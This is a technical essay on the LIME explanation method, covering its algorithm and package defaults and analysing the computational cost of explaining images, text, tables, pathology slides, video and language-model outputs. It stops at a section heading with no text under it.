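# Two limitations of LIME: the cost of explaining images and the gap between local and global explanation

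## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for classifiers and regression models of any kind. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs no access to a model's internals, only the ability to feed the model inputs and record the outputs. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

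LIME addresses the problem that many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow. A random forest may combine a thousand decision trees, and an image network has millions of parameters. People usually judge such models by their accuracy on held-out data (examples not used in training), but this can be misleading. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% held-out accuracy. When they explained one of its predictions with LIME, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

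Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, as a doctor might act on a model's diagnosis of flu. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed, on inputs nobody has examined. The LIME algorithm addresses trust in a prediction. They added a "pick step" to address trust in a model by selecting a few explained inputs for a person to look at.

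### The algorithm

LIME explains the prediction f(x) that a model f makes for an input x. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one chosen class, and LIME explains each class separately.

LIME starts by splitting x into interpretable components, which are parts of the input that a person can recognise. These are words in a text, columns in a table, and superpixels in an image. Superpixels are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels that LIME switches on or off as a unit. The model itself may use different inputs, such as three colour values per pixel or word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). The choice of components limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain this label because the tint covers the whole image.

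Once the components are fixed, LIME describes any altered copy of the input with a mask, written z′, which has a 1 for each component that is kept and a 0 for each one that is removed. The original input's mask is all ones. LIME draws N masks at random and turns each into a perturbed sample z, such as the image with some patches greyed out or the document with some words deleted. Most models cannot accept a table row with a missing column, so for tables LIME redraws the column values using statistics from the training data and records a 1 wherever the new value falls in the same category or range as the old one.

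LIME then runs the model f on every perturbed sample z and stores the output f(z). Each run on one input counts as one model call, even when inputs are batched, so a batch of 10 inputs counts as 10 calls. An explanation that uses N perturbed samples therefore takes N calls, and this is the slow part when f is a large image network.

Some perturbed samples resemble x closely and others barely at all. Since the aim is to describe the model near x, LIME weights each sample with an exponential kernel:

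πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the input x and the sample z, and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to x gets weight 1. At a distance of σ the weight is about 0.37, and at 2σ it is about 0.02. With a small σ, only near-copies of x have much influence, while a very large σ makes all samples count almost equally. Because D compares only inputs, a sample can have a high weight even if the model's output on it is completely different.

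LIME then fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the weighted samples. In the 2016 paper the surrogate is linear, g(z′) = w · z′, where w holds one coefficient per component. The fit minimises a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the N perturbed samples. Each term is the squared gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the sample's weight. A surrogate with hundreds of non-zero coefficients would be no easier to read than many of the models it stands in for, so the full objective adds a penalty for complexity:

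ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

ξ(x) is the finished explanation, G is the family of surrogates under consideration, and Ω(g) measures how complicated a surrogate is. For sparse linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero when g has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity otherwise, which amounts to a hard cap of K components. Solving this exactly is intractable, so they use an approximation they call K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression whose penalty drives coefficients to exactly zero. K-Lasso uses it to choose K components, and then finds their coefficients by least squares.

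The last step is to read off the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the component's presence raises the output for the chosen class, and a negative one means that it lowers the output. The project's README gives an example from the newsgroup data, in which the classifier assigns a post a 0.58 probability of being atheist, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.11 towards that class. Deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.58 − 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.33 (the README prints 0.31, a subtraction error). This is the surrogate's estimate, and running the classifier once more, on the shortened post, would check it.

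### A worked example

Suppose an image has three superpixels, and that for some class the model returns

f = 0.1 + 0.6·z1 + 0.2·z1·z2

where each z is 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The first superpixel matters a great deal. The second matters only when the first is also visible, and the third not at all. In practice nobody would know this formula, and LIME would have only the outputs to go on. With three superpixels there are just eight masks, so all of them fit in a table, next to the values of the best-fitting line.

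| z1 | z2 | z3 | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The surrogate here is the ordinary least-squares line, with every mask weighted equally and no cap on the number of components:

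g = 0.05 + 0.7·z1 + 0.1·z2 + 0·z3

Because the eight masks cover every combination once, each coefficient is the difference between two averages. The model's mean output is 0.8 over the four masks with the first superpixel visible and 0.1 over the four with it hidden, so the first coefficient is 0.7. For the second superpixel the means are 0.5 and 0.4, so the coefficient is 0.1. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives the general version of this rule for the image version of LIME. With many samples and a very wide kernel, a superpixel's coefficient approaches twice the difference between the mean output when that superpixel is visible and the mean output overall. For the first superpixel that is 2 × (0.8 − 0.45), or 0.7 again.

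This explanation is mostly right, because it ranks the superpixels correctly and gives the irrelevant one a coefficient of zero. But for the full image, the input being explained, the surrogate gives 0.05 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.85, while the model gives 0.9. The linear surrogate has no term for two superpixels acting together, so the fit spreads the 0.2 from the product across the intercept and the first two coefficients. The second superpixel's coefficient of 0.1 is an average of two effects. Hiding that superpixel lowers the model's output by 0.2 if the first is visible and by nothing if the first is hidden. In the full image the first superpixel is visible, so the effect is 0.2, twice the coefficient.

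With each explanation, the package also returns an R² score, which is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In this example, R² is 0.98. The score roughly measures local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the model near the explained input, but it can evidently be high even when a coefficient is off by half.

### The Python package and its defaults

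Most people meet LIME as a Python package that Ribeiro maintains. Its documentation, *lime package*, lists separate defaults for each kind of data.

| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Batch size | 10 | no setting | no setting |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

The kernel width of 25 for text is equivalent to the 0.25 for images. Cosine distances between masks never exceed 1, but the source code multiplies text distances by 100 before applying the kernel. No batch size is listed for text because the package passes all 5,000 altered documents to the prediction function at once, leaving any batching to the user. These defaults appear to be settled, since Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, an index entry for the project from May 2025, dates the last change to the repository to July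 2024.

The LIME package runs a somewhat different algorithm from the one in the 2016 paper. The most visible change is that it fits the surrogate with ridge regression by default, which penalizes squared coefficients and so shrinks them without setting any to exactly zero. The paper's Lasso selection is still available as an option. For text and tables, the package keeps 10 components by default and picks them by the size of their weights in a preliminary ridge fit. For images the cap is 100,000, far more superpixels than any ordinary segmentation produces, so every superpixel keeps its coefficient. The display function highlights only the top five, which makes an image explanation look sparse even though the surrogate usually isn't. The ridge penalty makes little difference at the default settings, and Garreau and Mardaoui drop it from their analysis on the grounds that its effect is negligible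 with 1,000 samples and around 100 superpixels.

The paper and the package also create masks differently. In the paper, LIME first draws how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. For text, the package works similarly, drawing the number of distinct words to delete and then the words. For images, it flips a fair coin for each superpixel, which gives the surrogate a different mix of samples to learn from. Garreau and Mardaoui show an image that splits into 72 superpixels. Coin flips hide about 36 of them in a typical sample, and an image with only two or three patches missing will practically never turn up. The paper's scheme produces such near-complete images regularly. The package does always include the untouched original as the first of the 1,000 samples.

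The package also differs from the paper in smaller ways. It replaces a hidden superpixel with the superpixel's average colour, whereas the paper greys it out. For images, the paper suggests straight-line (L2) distance, but the package uses cosine distance between masks. The package's kernel has 2σ² in the denominator where the paper's has σ², so a given width σ reaches about 1.4 times as far.

With the default kernel, the full three-superpixel image gets weight 1, a mask with one superpixel hidden gets 0.76, a mask with two hidden gets 0.24, and the mask with everything hidden gets almost 0. Refitting the line to the same eight outputs with these weights, and ignoring the ridge penalty, raises the first coefficient from 0.7 to about 0.75 and the second from 0.1 to about 0.15. The surrogate's value for the full image rises to 0.88, closer to the model's 0.9. The weighting improves the fit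 at the full image, as intended, but the second coefficient is still below 0.2, the amount the model's output drops when only that superpixel is hidden.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes what drives the model's output at and near one input, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs.

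## Why explaining an image is slow

A single local explanation can take a long time when the input is an image, because LIME has to run an image network on about a thousand altered copies of it. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, divides the procedure into segmentation, perturbation and sampling, and attribution. The running time divides along the same lines:

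T = T_seg + N · (t_build + t_model) + T_fit

T_seg is the time LIME takes to cut the image into superpixels, t_build is the time to build one altered image, t_model is the time for one model call, and T_fit is the time to fit the surrogate. LIME segments the image and fits the surrogate once per explanation, but it builds an altered image and calls the model N times. The Python package sets N to 1,000 by default.

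Suppose LIME uses 1,000 altered images, segmentation takes 1 second, building each altered image takes 1 millisecond, each model call takes 100 milliseconds and the fit takes 10 milliseconds. The explanation then takes about 102 seconds, of which model calls take 100. If a faster processor cuts each call to 2 milliseconds, the total falls to about 4 seconds, and segmentation and building the altered images take about half of that.

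Fitting the surrogate takes little computation in either case. A linear model with N samples and d components takes roughly N·d² multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to fit, which is 10 million for 1,000 samples and 100 superpixels. One call to VGG16, a widely used image classifier, takes about 15.5 billion, so the fit takes less than a thousandth of the computation of a single call.

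Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the time to compute f(x) and on N, not on the size of the training set. Pedersen (2018) explains in *lime v0.4*, which announced image support in the R version of LIME, that the software uses training data only to detect that the inputs are images, so any picture will do.

Explaining several classes takes only slightly longer than explaining one. One call to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, returns scores for all 1,000 classes. LIME can keep these scores and fit a separate surrogate for each class of interest. In one run, Pedersen explained two labels for a photograph of a kitten, "Egyptian cat" and "tabby", which VGG16 gave probabilities of 0.49 and 0.15. The second label required one more small regression and no further calls to the classifier.

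Superpixels also reduce the computation needed. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a plain least-squares fit with one coefficient per pixel would need at least that many samples. The 72 superpixels in Garreau and Mardaoui's example need far fewer. According to the documentation of Xplique, another Python library that includes LIME, the computation may take very long if the components are tiny. For example, dividing a 299 by 299 image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels makes more than 22,000 components.

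### What one model call costs

Pedersen's post lists the layers of VGG16, from which we can calculate the number of operations in one call. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and apply the same weights at every position. The second layer applies its 36,864 weights at 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, which takes 1.85 billion multiply-adds. All 16 layers with weights take a total of 15.5 billion.

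A layer's number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation it does. VGG16's second layer holds less than 0.03% of the network's 138 million parameters but does 12% of the computation. The largest layer, near the end, holds 103 million parameters and does less than 1%, because it uses each parameter only once per image.

A random forest needs far fewer operations than VGG16. To classify one row of a table, a forest of 1,000 trees follows a single path down each tree and makes one comparison at each fork. If the paths are 20 forks long, this takes 20,000 comparisons, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than the multiply-adds in one VGG16 call. The difference in running time is much smaller, because graphics processors (GPUs) carry out thousands of multiplications at once. But LIME calls the model N times, which multiplies the time of one call by N.

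Running VGG16 on 1,000 samples takes 15.5 trillion multiply-adds. A processor that sustains 100 billion per second would need about two and a half minutes, and one that sustains 10 trillion about 1.5 seconds. Hiding superpixels does not reduce the work, because an ordinary convolutional network performs the same multiplications on a flat grey patch as on a detailed one.

The default batch of 10 lets a GPU process 10 altered images together and keeps memory use low. At four bytes per colour value, 1,000 images of VGG16's input size take up about 600 megabytes, while 10 take up about 6 megabytes, so Pedersen tells users not to worry about running out of memory.

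### Timings from 2016 to 2026

In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google, took around 10 minutes. They did not state how many samples (N) they used for images. If N was 1,000, each sample took 0.6 seconds, and if it was 5,000, as it was when they timed a random forest, each took 0.12 seconds. In the LIME repository's contributors' guide, the developer lists getting images to work "in a reasonable time" as a goal. He writes that the paper's explanations took a few minutes, which he considers too slow.

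Two years later, Pedersen gave a similar account of the R version, which created 1,000 new images per explanation by default. He told users to expect the computation to take minutes. He attributed this to the classifier rather than to LIME, and expected explanations to get faster as classifiers did.

Pedersen also noted that users usually have to adjust the superpixels for each image. If they are too small, hiding one has no visible effect on the output, and if they are too large, the whole subject may end up in one or two of them. Every new segmentation requires a new set of model calls, because the stored outputs belong to masks over the old superpixels. The R package can display the superpixels beforehand, so users can choose a segmentation without running the model.

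In the most recent measurement, *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) timed standard LIME on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, using the InceptionV3 network on an NVIDIA L40 GPU. The mean was 4.43 seconds per image, with a standard deviation of 0.10 seconds. A small spread is expected because the network performs the same operations on every image. The paper describes 1,000 samples as typical, so the time per sample would be about 4.4 milliseconds. If the total includes segmentation and the surrogate fit, building an altered image and running the model on it takes somewhat less than that.

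| | 2016 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inception | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
| Samples | not stated | 1,000 | typically 1,000 |
| Hardware | not stated | not stated | NVIDIA L40 GPU |
| Time per explanation | about 10 minutes | "minutes" | 4.4 seconds |

Ten minutes is about 135 times as long as 4.4 seconds, but this ratio does not measure how much LIME has improved, because the networks and software differ. The 2016 figure comes without the number of samples or the hardware used, and Pedersen's figure is a general warning rather than a measurement. Faster hardware probably explains much of the drop, since the package still makes 1,000 calls by default.

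A timing means little without the number of samples. Xplique's default is 150, so at 4.4 milliseconds per sample an explanation would take about 0.7 seconds. Someone who compared the two libraries at their default settings might conclude that Xplique's implementation was faster, when it had only used fewer samples.

With an ordinary classifier on a modern GPU, LIME is no longer slow for a person who wants to examine one image, but it is still slow compared with the model it explains. An explanation with 1,000 samples needs 1,000 calls to the classifier, while a prediction needs one, however fast the classifier is. This rules out uses in which explanations have to keep up with predictions. *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024), a paper on explaining video models, takes 100 milliseconds as the limit for a real-time response, which leaves time for only 22 samples at 4.4 milliseconds each. The time also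 adds up when explaining a whole collection of images, and users without a GPU may still have to wait minutes for a single explanation.

### Filling hidden patches with generated content

Painting hidden superpixels in their average colour takes very little computation on a small image. But the results look unnatural, and a superpixel hardly changes if its average colour is close to the original. The outline of a flat patch can also reveal what was there. Lindl and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing the replacement colour on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important superpixel with any of them.

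They then filled the hidden areas with an inpainting network, a generative model that replaces missing parts of a picture with plausible content. Each sample now goes through both the inpainting network and the classifier that LIME is explaining. They tested two inpainting networks, DeepFill and the newer LaMa, on the same GPU.

| Filling | Mean time | Added time per sample | Distance from real photographs |
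|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 4.4 s | none | 30.5 |
| DeepFill | 8.7 s | 4.3 ms | 56.5 |
| LaMa | 12.1 s | 7.7 ms | 6.7 |

The last column is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal activations on real and altered images. Lower values mean the altered images are more like real ones. The added time per sample is the increase in the mean divided by 1,000.

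With LaMa, inpainting takes about 63% of the total time, so t_build is now larger than t_model. Pedersen's diagnosis doesn't hold here, because inpainting would still take more than 7 seconds even if the classifier took no time.

LaMa also needs a correction that adds time. Superpixels often miss the edge of an object, and LaMa can reconstruct the object from what remains. In one photograph it redrew three rose hips that it was supposed to remove. Lindl and colleagues prevent this by enlarging the hidden areas by a few pixels. An 8-pixel margin adds less than half a second, bringing the mean to 12.6 seconds. The increase is small because they enlarge each superpixel once, before the sampling starts, instead of once per sample.

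Whether the extra time is worth it depends on the purpose. Lindl and colleagues scored the explanations by cropping each image to its most important region and checking how confidently the classifier still recognised it, with lower scores being better. LaMa with a 3-pixel margin had a mean score of −1.82, compared with −1.63 for standard LIME, and took 2.8 times as long. The average gain is modest, but the difference can be decisive for a single image, as with the plaster. Diffusion models produce more convincing fillings but would take even longer. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa partly because it has only 27 million parameters.

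### Very large images

Building altered images can take most of the time even without a generative model. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) timed LIME on 2,048 × 2,048-pixel images, with 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. It took 171 seconds. KernelSHAP, a related method that also fits a linear model to masked copies of an image, made 1,002 model calls and finished in 4.9 seconds, so the model calls probably account for no more than a few of LIME's 171 seconds.

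A likely cause is the code that the LIME package uses to build its samples. For each sample, it copies the full image and then searches the map of superpixels once for every superpixel it hides. A typical sample hides about 25 of the 50 superpixels, and each search covers 4.2 million pixels, so each sample requires more than 100 million checks. These all run on the CPU while the GPU is idle. Better code could remove most of this delay without changing the explanation.

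Larger images also make the explanation coarser. Danese and colleagues kept 50 superpixels at every image size, which lets N stay at 1,000. In an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, each superpixel then covers about 1.3 million pixels on average. The evidence for a prediction may take up less than 0.01% of such an image, or fewer than 6,700 pixels. Smaller superpixels could show its location more precisely, but the surrogate would then have more coefficients and need more samples to estimate them.

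Explaining an image takes the most computation in pathology, where scanners turn tissue sections into images of a billion pixels or more. Danese and colleagues explained DSMIL, a classifier that detects tumours in slides of lymph nodes. DSMIL cuts a slide into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, encodes each patch as a list of numbers with a convolutional network, and combines the results into a score for the slide. A slide can have around 18,000 patches that contain tissue, so a single call to DSMIL may run the convolutional network thousands of times.

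On NVIDIA H100 GPUs, LIME took a median of 19 minutes per slide with 256 samples and 1.1 hours with 1,000, or roughly 4 seconds per call. Danese and colleagues extrapolated the per-slide times from 12 timed calls on each of five slides.

Most of that work is unnecessary if the masks follow the patch boundaries. A patch that stays visible has the same encoding in every sample, so the software can compute it once and store it. The slide classifier's tissue filter usually discards hidden patches, since a nearly uniform square does not look like tissue. Only the last stage, which combines the encodings, has to run again for each sample. The one-off encoding step took a median of 37 seconds, after which LIME took a median of 1.37 seconds for 256 samples and 1.83 seconds for 1,000.

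These two timings let us estimate the terms of the running-time formula. The additional 744 samples took 0.46 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds each, so the steps that run only once took about 1.2 seconds. Storing the encodings cuts the time per sample from seconds to less than a millisecond, and these one-time steps then take up most of the total.

The shortcut requires the user to separate the model's patch encoder from its final stage, which is impossible with a commercial product that accepts a slide and returns a score. The shortcut also does not make the explanations accurate. With 1,000 samples, the patch that LIME ranked highest was at least half tumour on only 19% of the slides. The figure was 89%, with a median of 178 calls, for the search method that Danese and colleagues propose, which repeatedly subdivides the regions that affect the score.

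*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanation methods for tissue images. It names computation as a main practical constraint on methods that alter the input, such as LIME, and gives the example of methods like RISE, which need thousands of model calls per slide. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked image. The other constraint the review names is realism, because a patch painted in a solid colour does not look like tissue and so distorts the explanation.

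### Video and models behind a paid interface

Video multiplies the number of calls by the number of frames. Wang and Liu applied LIME separately to frames taken at regular intervals from clips of human actions, with 1,000 samples per frame. This took a mean of 46.8 seconds per clip on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. Explaining each frame on its own also misses anything that depends on the order of the frames, such as whether a person is opening or closing a door.

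They compared LIME with their own method, which reads the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the clip influences the processing of the others. The model already computes these weights when it makes a prediction, so the explanation took only 0.16 seconds. That method works only on transformers, the type of network that uses attention, and requires access to the model's internals. LIME has neither restriction, which is partly why it took 46 seconds longer.

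*Disentangling Where and When* (2026) reports 7 to 18 seconds per clip for other video methods, which find the important regions by adjusting a mask over 500 rounds. Each round runs the model forwards and then backwards to calculate how the mask should change. These times are shorter than those Wang and Liu measured for frame-by-frame LIME, but the hardware and the video models differ.

Explaining the output of large vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, may be expensive as well as slow. Many users reach these models through an interface that charges for each request, so an explanation with 1,000 samples requires 1,000 paid requests. At an assumed price of one cent per request, explaining one image would cost 10 dollars. At two seconds per request, the calls would take 33 minutes one after another, or 100 seconds if the provider allowed 20 at a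 time. An outside user cannot store intermediate results as Danese and colleagues did.

LIME also needs a number for each altered image, such as the probability of a particular answer. If the interface returns only text, the user has to send each one several times and count how often the answer appears. With ten repetitions, the same explanation would take 10,000 requests and cost 100 dollars.

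## Why text and tables usually cost less, and when they do not

By default, LIME calls the model 5,000 times to explain a table row or a text and 1,000 times to explain an image. Explaining rows and texts is still usually faster, because the models that handle them tend to be small and each call takes very little time. This advantage shrinks or disappears when the text is long or the model is large.

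### How LIME alters table rows and texts

To alter a table row, LIME redraws the value in every column. For a categorical column, such as type of contract, it picks a category at random, using the frequencies in the training data. For a numerical column, the package by default divides the training values into quartiles (four ranges, each holding a quarter of the values), picks one range and draws a number within it. If the quartiles of an age column meet at 30, 42 and 58 and the person in the row is 35, a redrawn age of 40 gets a 1 in the mask because it lies in the same range, and an age of 61 gets a 0. Each numerical column has about a one in four chance of keeping its range, so in a row with 20 such columns a typical sample matches the original in about five. The samples therefore come from all over the training data, and only the kernel weights make the explanation local.

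LIME alters a text by deleting words. According to the documentation of the *lime package*, each distinct word is one component by default, and deleting it removes every occurrence. This suits models that only count words. For models that use word order, the user can make each position a separate component, and LIME then replaces hidden words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". Short texts have few possible masks. Ten distinct words allow only 1,024, so at least 3,976 of the 5,000 samples must be repeats, but the package still runs the model on them.

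Building these samples takes little work. For a table with 19 columns, 5,000 altered rows contain 95,000 values, fewer than the 150,528 colour values in a single 224 by 224 image. LIME also passes all the rows to the model in one batch, so any fixed startup delay occurs only once.

### Timings for small models

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop, without a GPU or parallel processing, or at most 0.6 milliseconds per sample. Explaining an Inception prediction took them 10 minutes, at least 200 times as long.

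A more recent example is *Compile faster Lime and consistency of contributions*, a tutorial for Shapash, a Python library that displays explanations. The model is a forest of 100 trees that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company. With the default 5,000 samples per customer, LIME explained 100 customers in 4.62 seconds, or about 46 milliseconds each. The tutorial repeats the test with fewer samples.

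| Samples per row | Time for 100 rows |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.62 s |
| 2,000 | 2.66 s |
| 1,000 | 1.74 s |

Using a fifth of the samples reduces the time by only 62%. A straight line through the first and last figures gives about 7 microseconds per sample, plus 10 milliseconds per row for steps that run once, such as fitting the surrogate. This estimate is rough because the first run went through Shapash's own code and the other two called LIME directly. But the one-time steps clearly take a larger share of the time here than they do for a large image network.

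Running LIME on four processor cores instead of one cut the time from 4.62 to 3.33 seconds, a reduction of 28%, although the tutorial describes the new time as almost a quarter of the original. Starting the extra processes probably offset much of the gain on such a short job. At 46 milliseconds per row on one core, explaining the predictions for a million customers would take about 13 hours.

With a small model, choosing the components can also take a noticeable share of the time. If the user asks for six components or fewer, the package uses forward selection, which adds one component at a time and fits a regression for every candidate. Choosing 6 words out of 200 takes 1,185 regressions. A shorter explanation can therefore take longer to produce with the same number of model calls.

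### Larger text models

BERT, a language model often adapted to classify text, has 110 million parameters in its base version. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) counts the operations needed to explain its predictions. The paper's figures work out to about 2.7 billion operations per call for a 30-word sentence, or roughly one multiply-add per word for each weight in BERT's main layers. With 5,000 samples, explaining one sentence takes 13.6 trillion operations, nearly as many as the 15.5 trillion needed to explain VGG16's prediction for a photograph.

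They also measured running time, giving one set of figures for LIME and SHAP together. For 30-word sentences, an explanation took 41 seconds with 4,096 samples and 113 seconds with 8,192. LIME's default of 5,000 samples is between the two. Both times are far longer than the 4.4 seconds Lindl and colleagues measured for a photograph, though the hardware may differ.

These timings are only a rough guide. With 8,192 samples, a model three times the size of BERT took 74 seconds, less than BERT did, so something besides model size must have affected the results. The same paper reports that LIME took about an hour to explain 2,400 sentences when the researchers were preparing training data, or only about 1.5 seconds per sentence.

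The number of possible masks grows exponentially with sentence length, but LIME only samples from them, and by default it takes 5,000 samples however long the text is. Rahulamathavan and colleagues write that the computation grows exponentially too, but in their tests they chose to use more samples for longer sentences, from 256 for the shortest to 8,192 for the longest.

Longer texts take more computation per call, because BERT has to process every word. At a little under 200 words, one call takes as many operations as a call to VGG16.

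### Long documents

A small text model can also be slow to explain if the documents are long enough. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that assigns codes to pathology reports for US cancer registries. The network slides filters three, four or five words wide along the text and accepts reports of up to 3,000 words.

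In one study, LIME gave different explanations for the same report when researchers reran it with the default 5,000 samples. They scored each occurrence of a word separately, because a word can matter in one place and not in another. A long report could therefore have up to 3,000 components, which leaves fewer than two samples per coefficient. After repeated runs on hundreds of reports, they concluded that repeatable explanations needed at least about 50,000 samples.

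The increase raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. The reported total was roughly 80 hours for 1,000 reports, or 4.8 minutes each. That is 5.8 milliseconds per sample, slightly more than the 4.4 milliseconds for a photograph with InceptionV3 on a modern GPU.

The number of operations partly explains why. If the network represents each word with 300 numbers, a common choice, its filters need about 3.2 billion multiply-adds for a 3,000-word report. That is a fifth of what a call to VGG16 needs, but LIME makes 50 times as many calls. It also has to assemble 50,000 altered copies of the report, up to 150 million words in total.

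Dhaubhadel and colleagues switched to a method that uses the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. They say it takes 1 to 2 seconds per report, although their total of 50 minutes for 1,000 reports implies 3. This let them combine explanations of about 13,000 reports to look for patterns in the network's errors. LIME would have taken more than 1,000 hours to explain that many. They could compute the gradients because the network was their own.

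### Large language models

Explaining a large language model takes many calls, and each one is slow. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts LIME to models that return only text. The method hides whole sentences of the prompt, has the model answer again and measures how much the new answer differs from the original. Using sentences keeps the number of components low, but a 15-sentence prompt still has 32,768 possible combinations of hidden and visible sentences. The researchers capped the number of calls at 1,000, and their test prompts, which averaged about 15 sentences, consistently reached the cap.

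*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of decision-making by language models, lists the number of calls, total cost and median response time for eight models. It does not use LIME, but we can estimate the cost of an explanation from its figures.

| Model | 1,000 calls | 5,000 calls | Time for 1,000 calls, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.26 | $6.30 | 22 minutes |
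| GPT-5 Mini | $0.42 | $2.11 | 48 minutes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.15 | $0.74 | 17 minutes |
| Mistral-7B | $0.02 | $0.08 | 18 minutes |

One explanation is affordable with any of these models. The cost matters more for a company that wants to explain every decision, since 1,000 explanations with 5,000 calls each to Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost about $6,300. These models are inexpensive and the calls averaged fewer than 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), so larger models and longer prompts would cost more.

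The wait is much shorter if the requests run in parallel. In *LAMP* (2025), which describes a method similar to LIME for language models, 50 simultaneous requests took 1.2 seconds on average. At that rate, 5,000 requests would take two minutes, if the provider allowed so many.

Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, measured much longer times for LIME with only 60 samples per prompt: 113 seconds for a LLaMA model, 157 for an OpenAI model and 355 for a Claude model, or between 1.9 and 5.9 seconds per sample. A paper on the same work, *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025), identifies the OpenAI model as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is now old. At these rates, LIME's default of 5,000 samples would take between 2.6 and 8.2 hours. But at least one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", has only six words and so 64 possible masks, far fewer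 than 5,000.

Rezaee and colleagues propose training a separate network to produce the explanations. Training takes 20,000 calls to the language model, as many as LIME makes to explain 20 prompts, and each explanation after that takes none. However, LIME's explanations were slightly better on their main test. They asked the language model to answer again using only the prompt sentences that an explanation had selected, and then using only the remaining sentences. They scored each explanation by how much better the first of these two answers preserved a chosen sentence of the original answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIME scored 0.131 and their network 0.108.

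Generating the samples can also take a lot of computation when a language model writes them. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, so *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write 20 fluent variations of each text. The model writes all 20 in a single call, which limits the computation, and the classifier then has to process far fewer samples than with LIME's default.

### When an image is cheap to explain

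An image takes little time to explain if the classifier is small. A network in the style of LeNet, an early design for recognising handwritten digits in images of 32 by 32 pixels, needs about 420,000 multiply-adds per call. The 1,000 calls for an explanation therefore need about 420 million, less than 3% of a single call to VGG16. Segmenting the image and other fixed steps would probably take longer than the calls. Explaining a sentence with BERT should take more than 30,000 times as much computation as explaining a digit this way.

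The type of data is therefore only a rough guide to how long an explanation takes. The table below arranges the cases by time per sample and number of samples. Entries marked "est." were calculated rather than measured.

| Time per sample | About 60 samples | About 1,000 | About 5,000 | About 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ms | | Handwritten digit, small network: under 1 s (est.) | Customer record, 100 trees: 0.05 s; random forest, 1,000 trees: under 3 s | |
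| 4 to 14 ms | | Photograph, InceptionV3: 4.4 s | 30-word sentence, BERT: 41 to 113 s | Pathology report: about 5 minutes |
| 1 s or more | Short prompt, language model: 2 to 6 minutes | 15-sentence prompt, language model: 17 to 55 minutes (est.); tissue slide: 1.1 hours | Text, language model: 1.4 to 4.6 hours (est.) | |

The estimates for language models assume the calls run one after another. Table rows appear only in the fastest group, but explaining them could be slow too. If a web service took one second to score each customer, explaining one score with 5,000 samples would take 83 minutes.

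## How many model calls are needed, and how to need fewer

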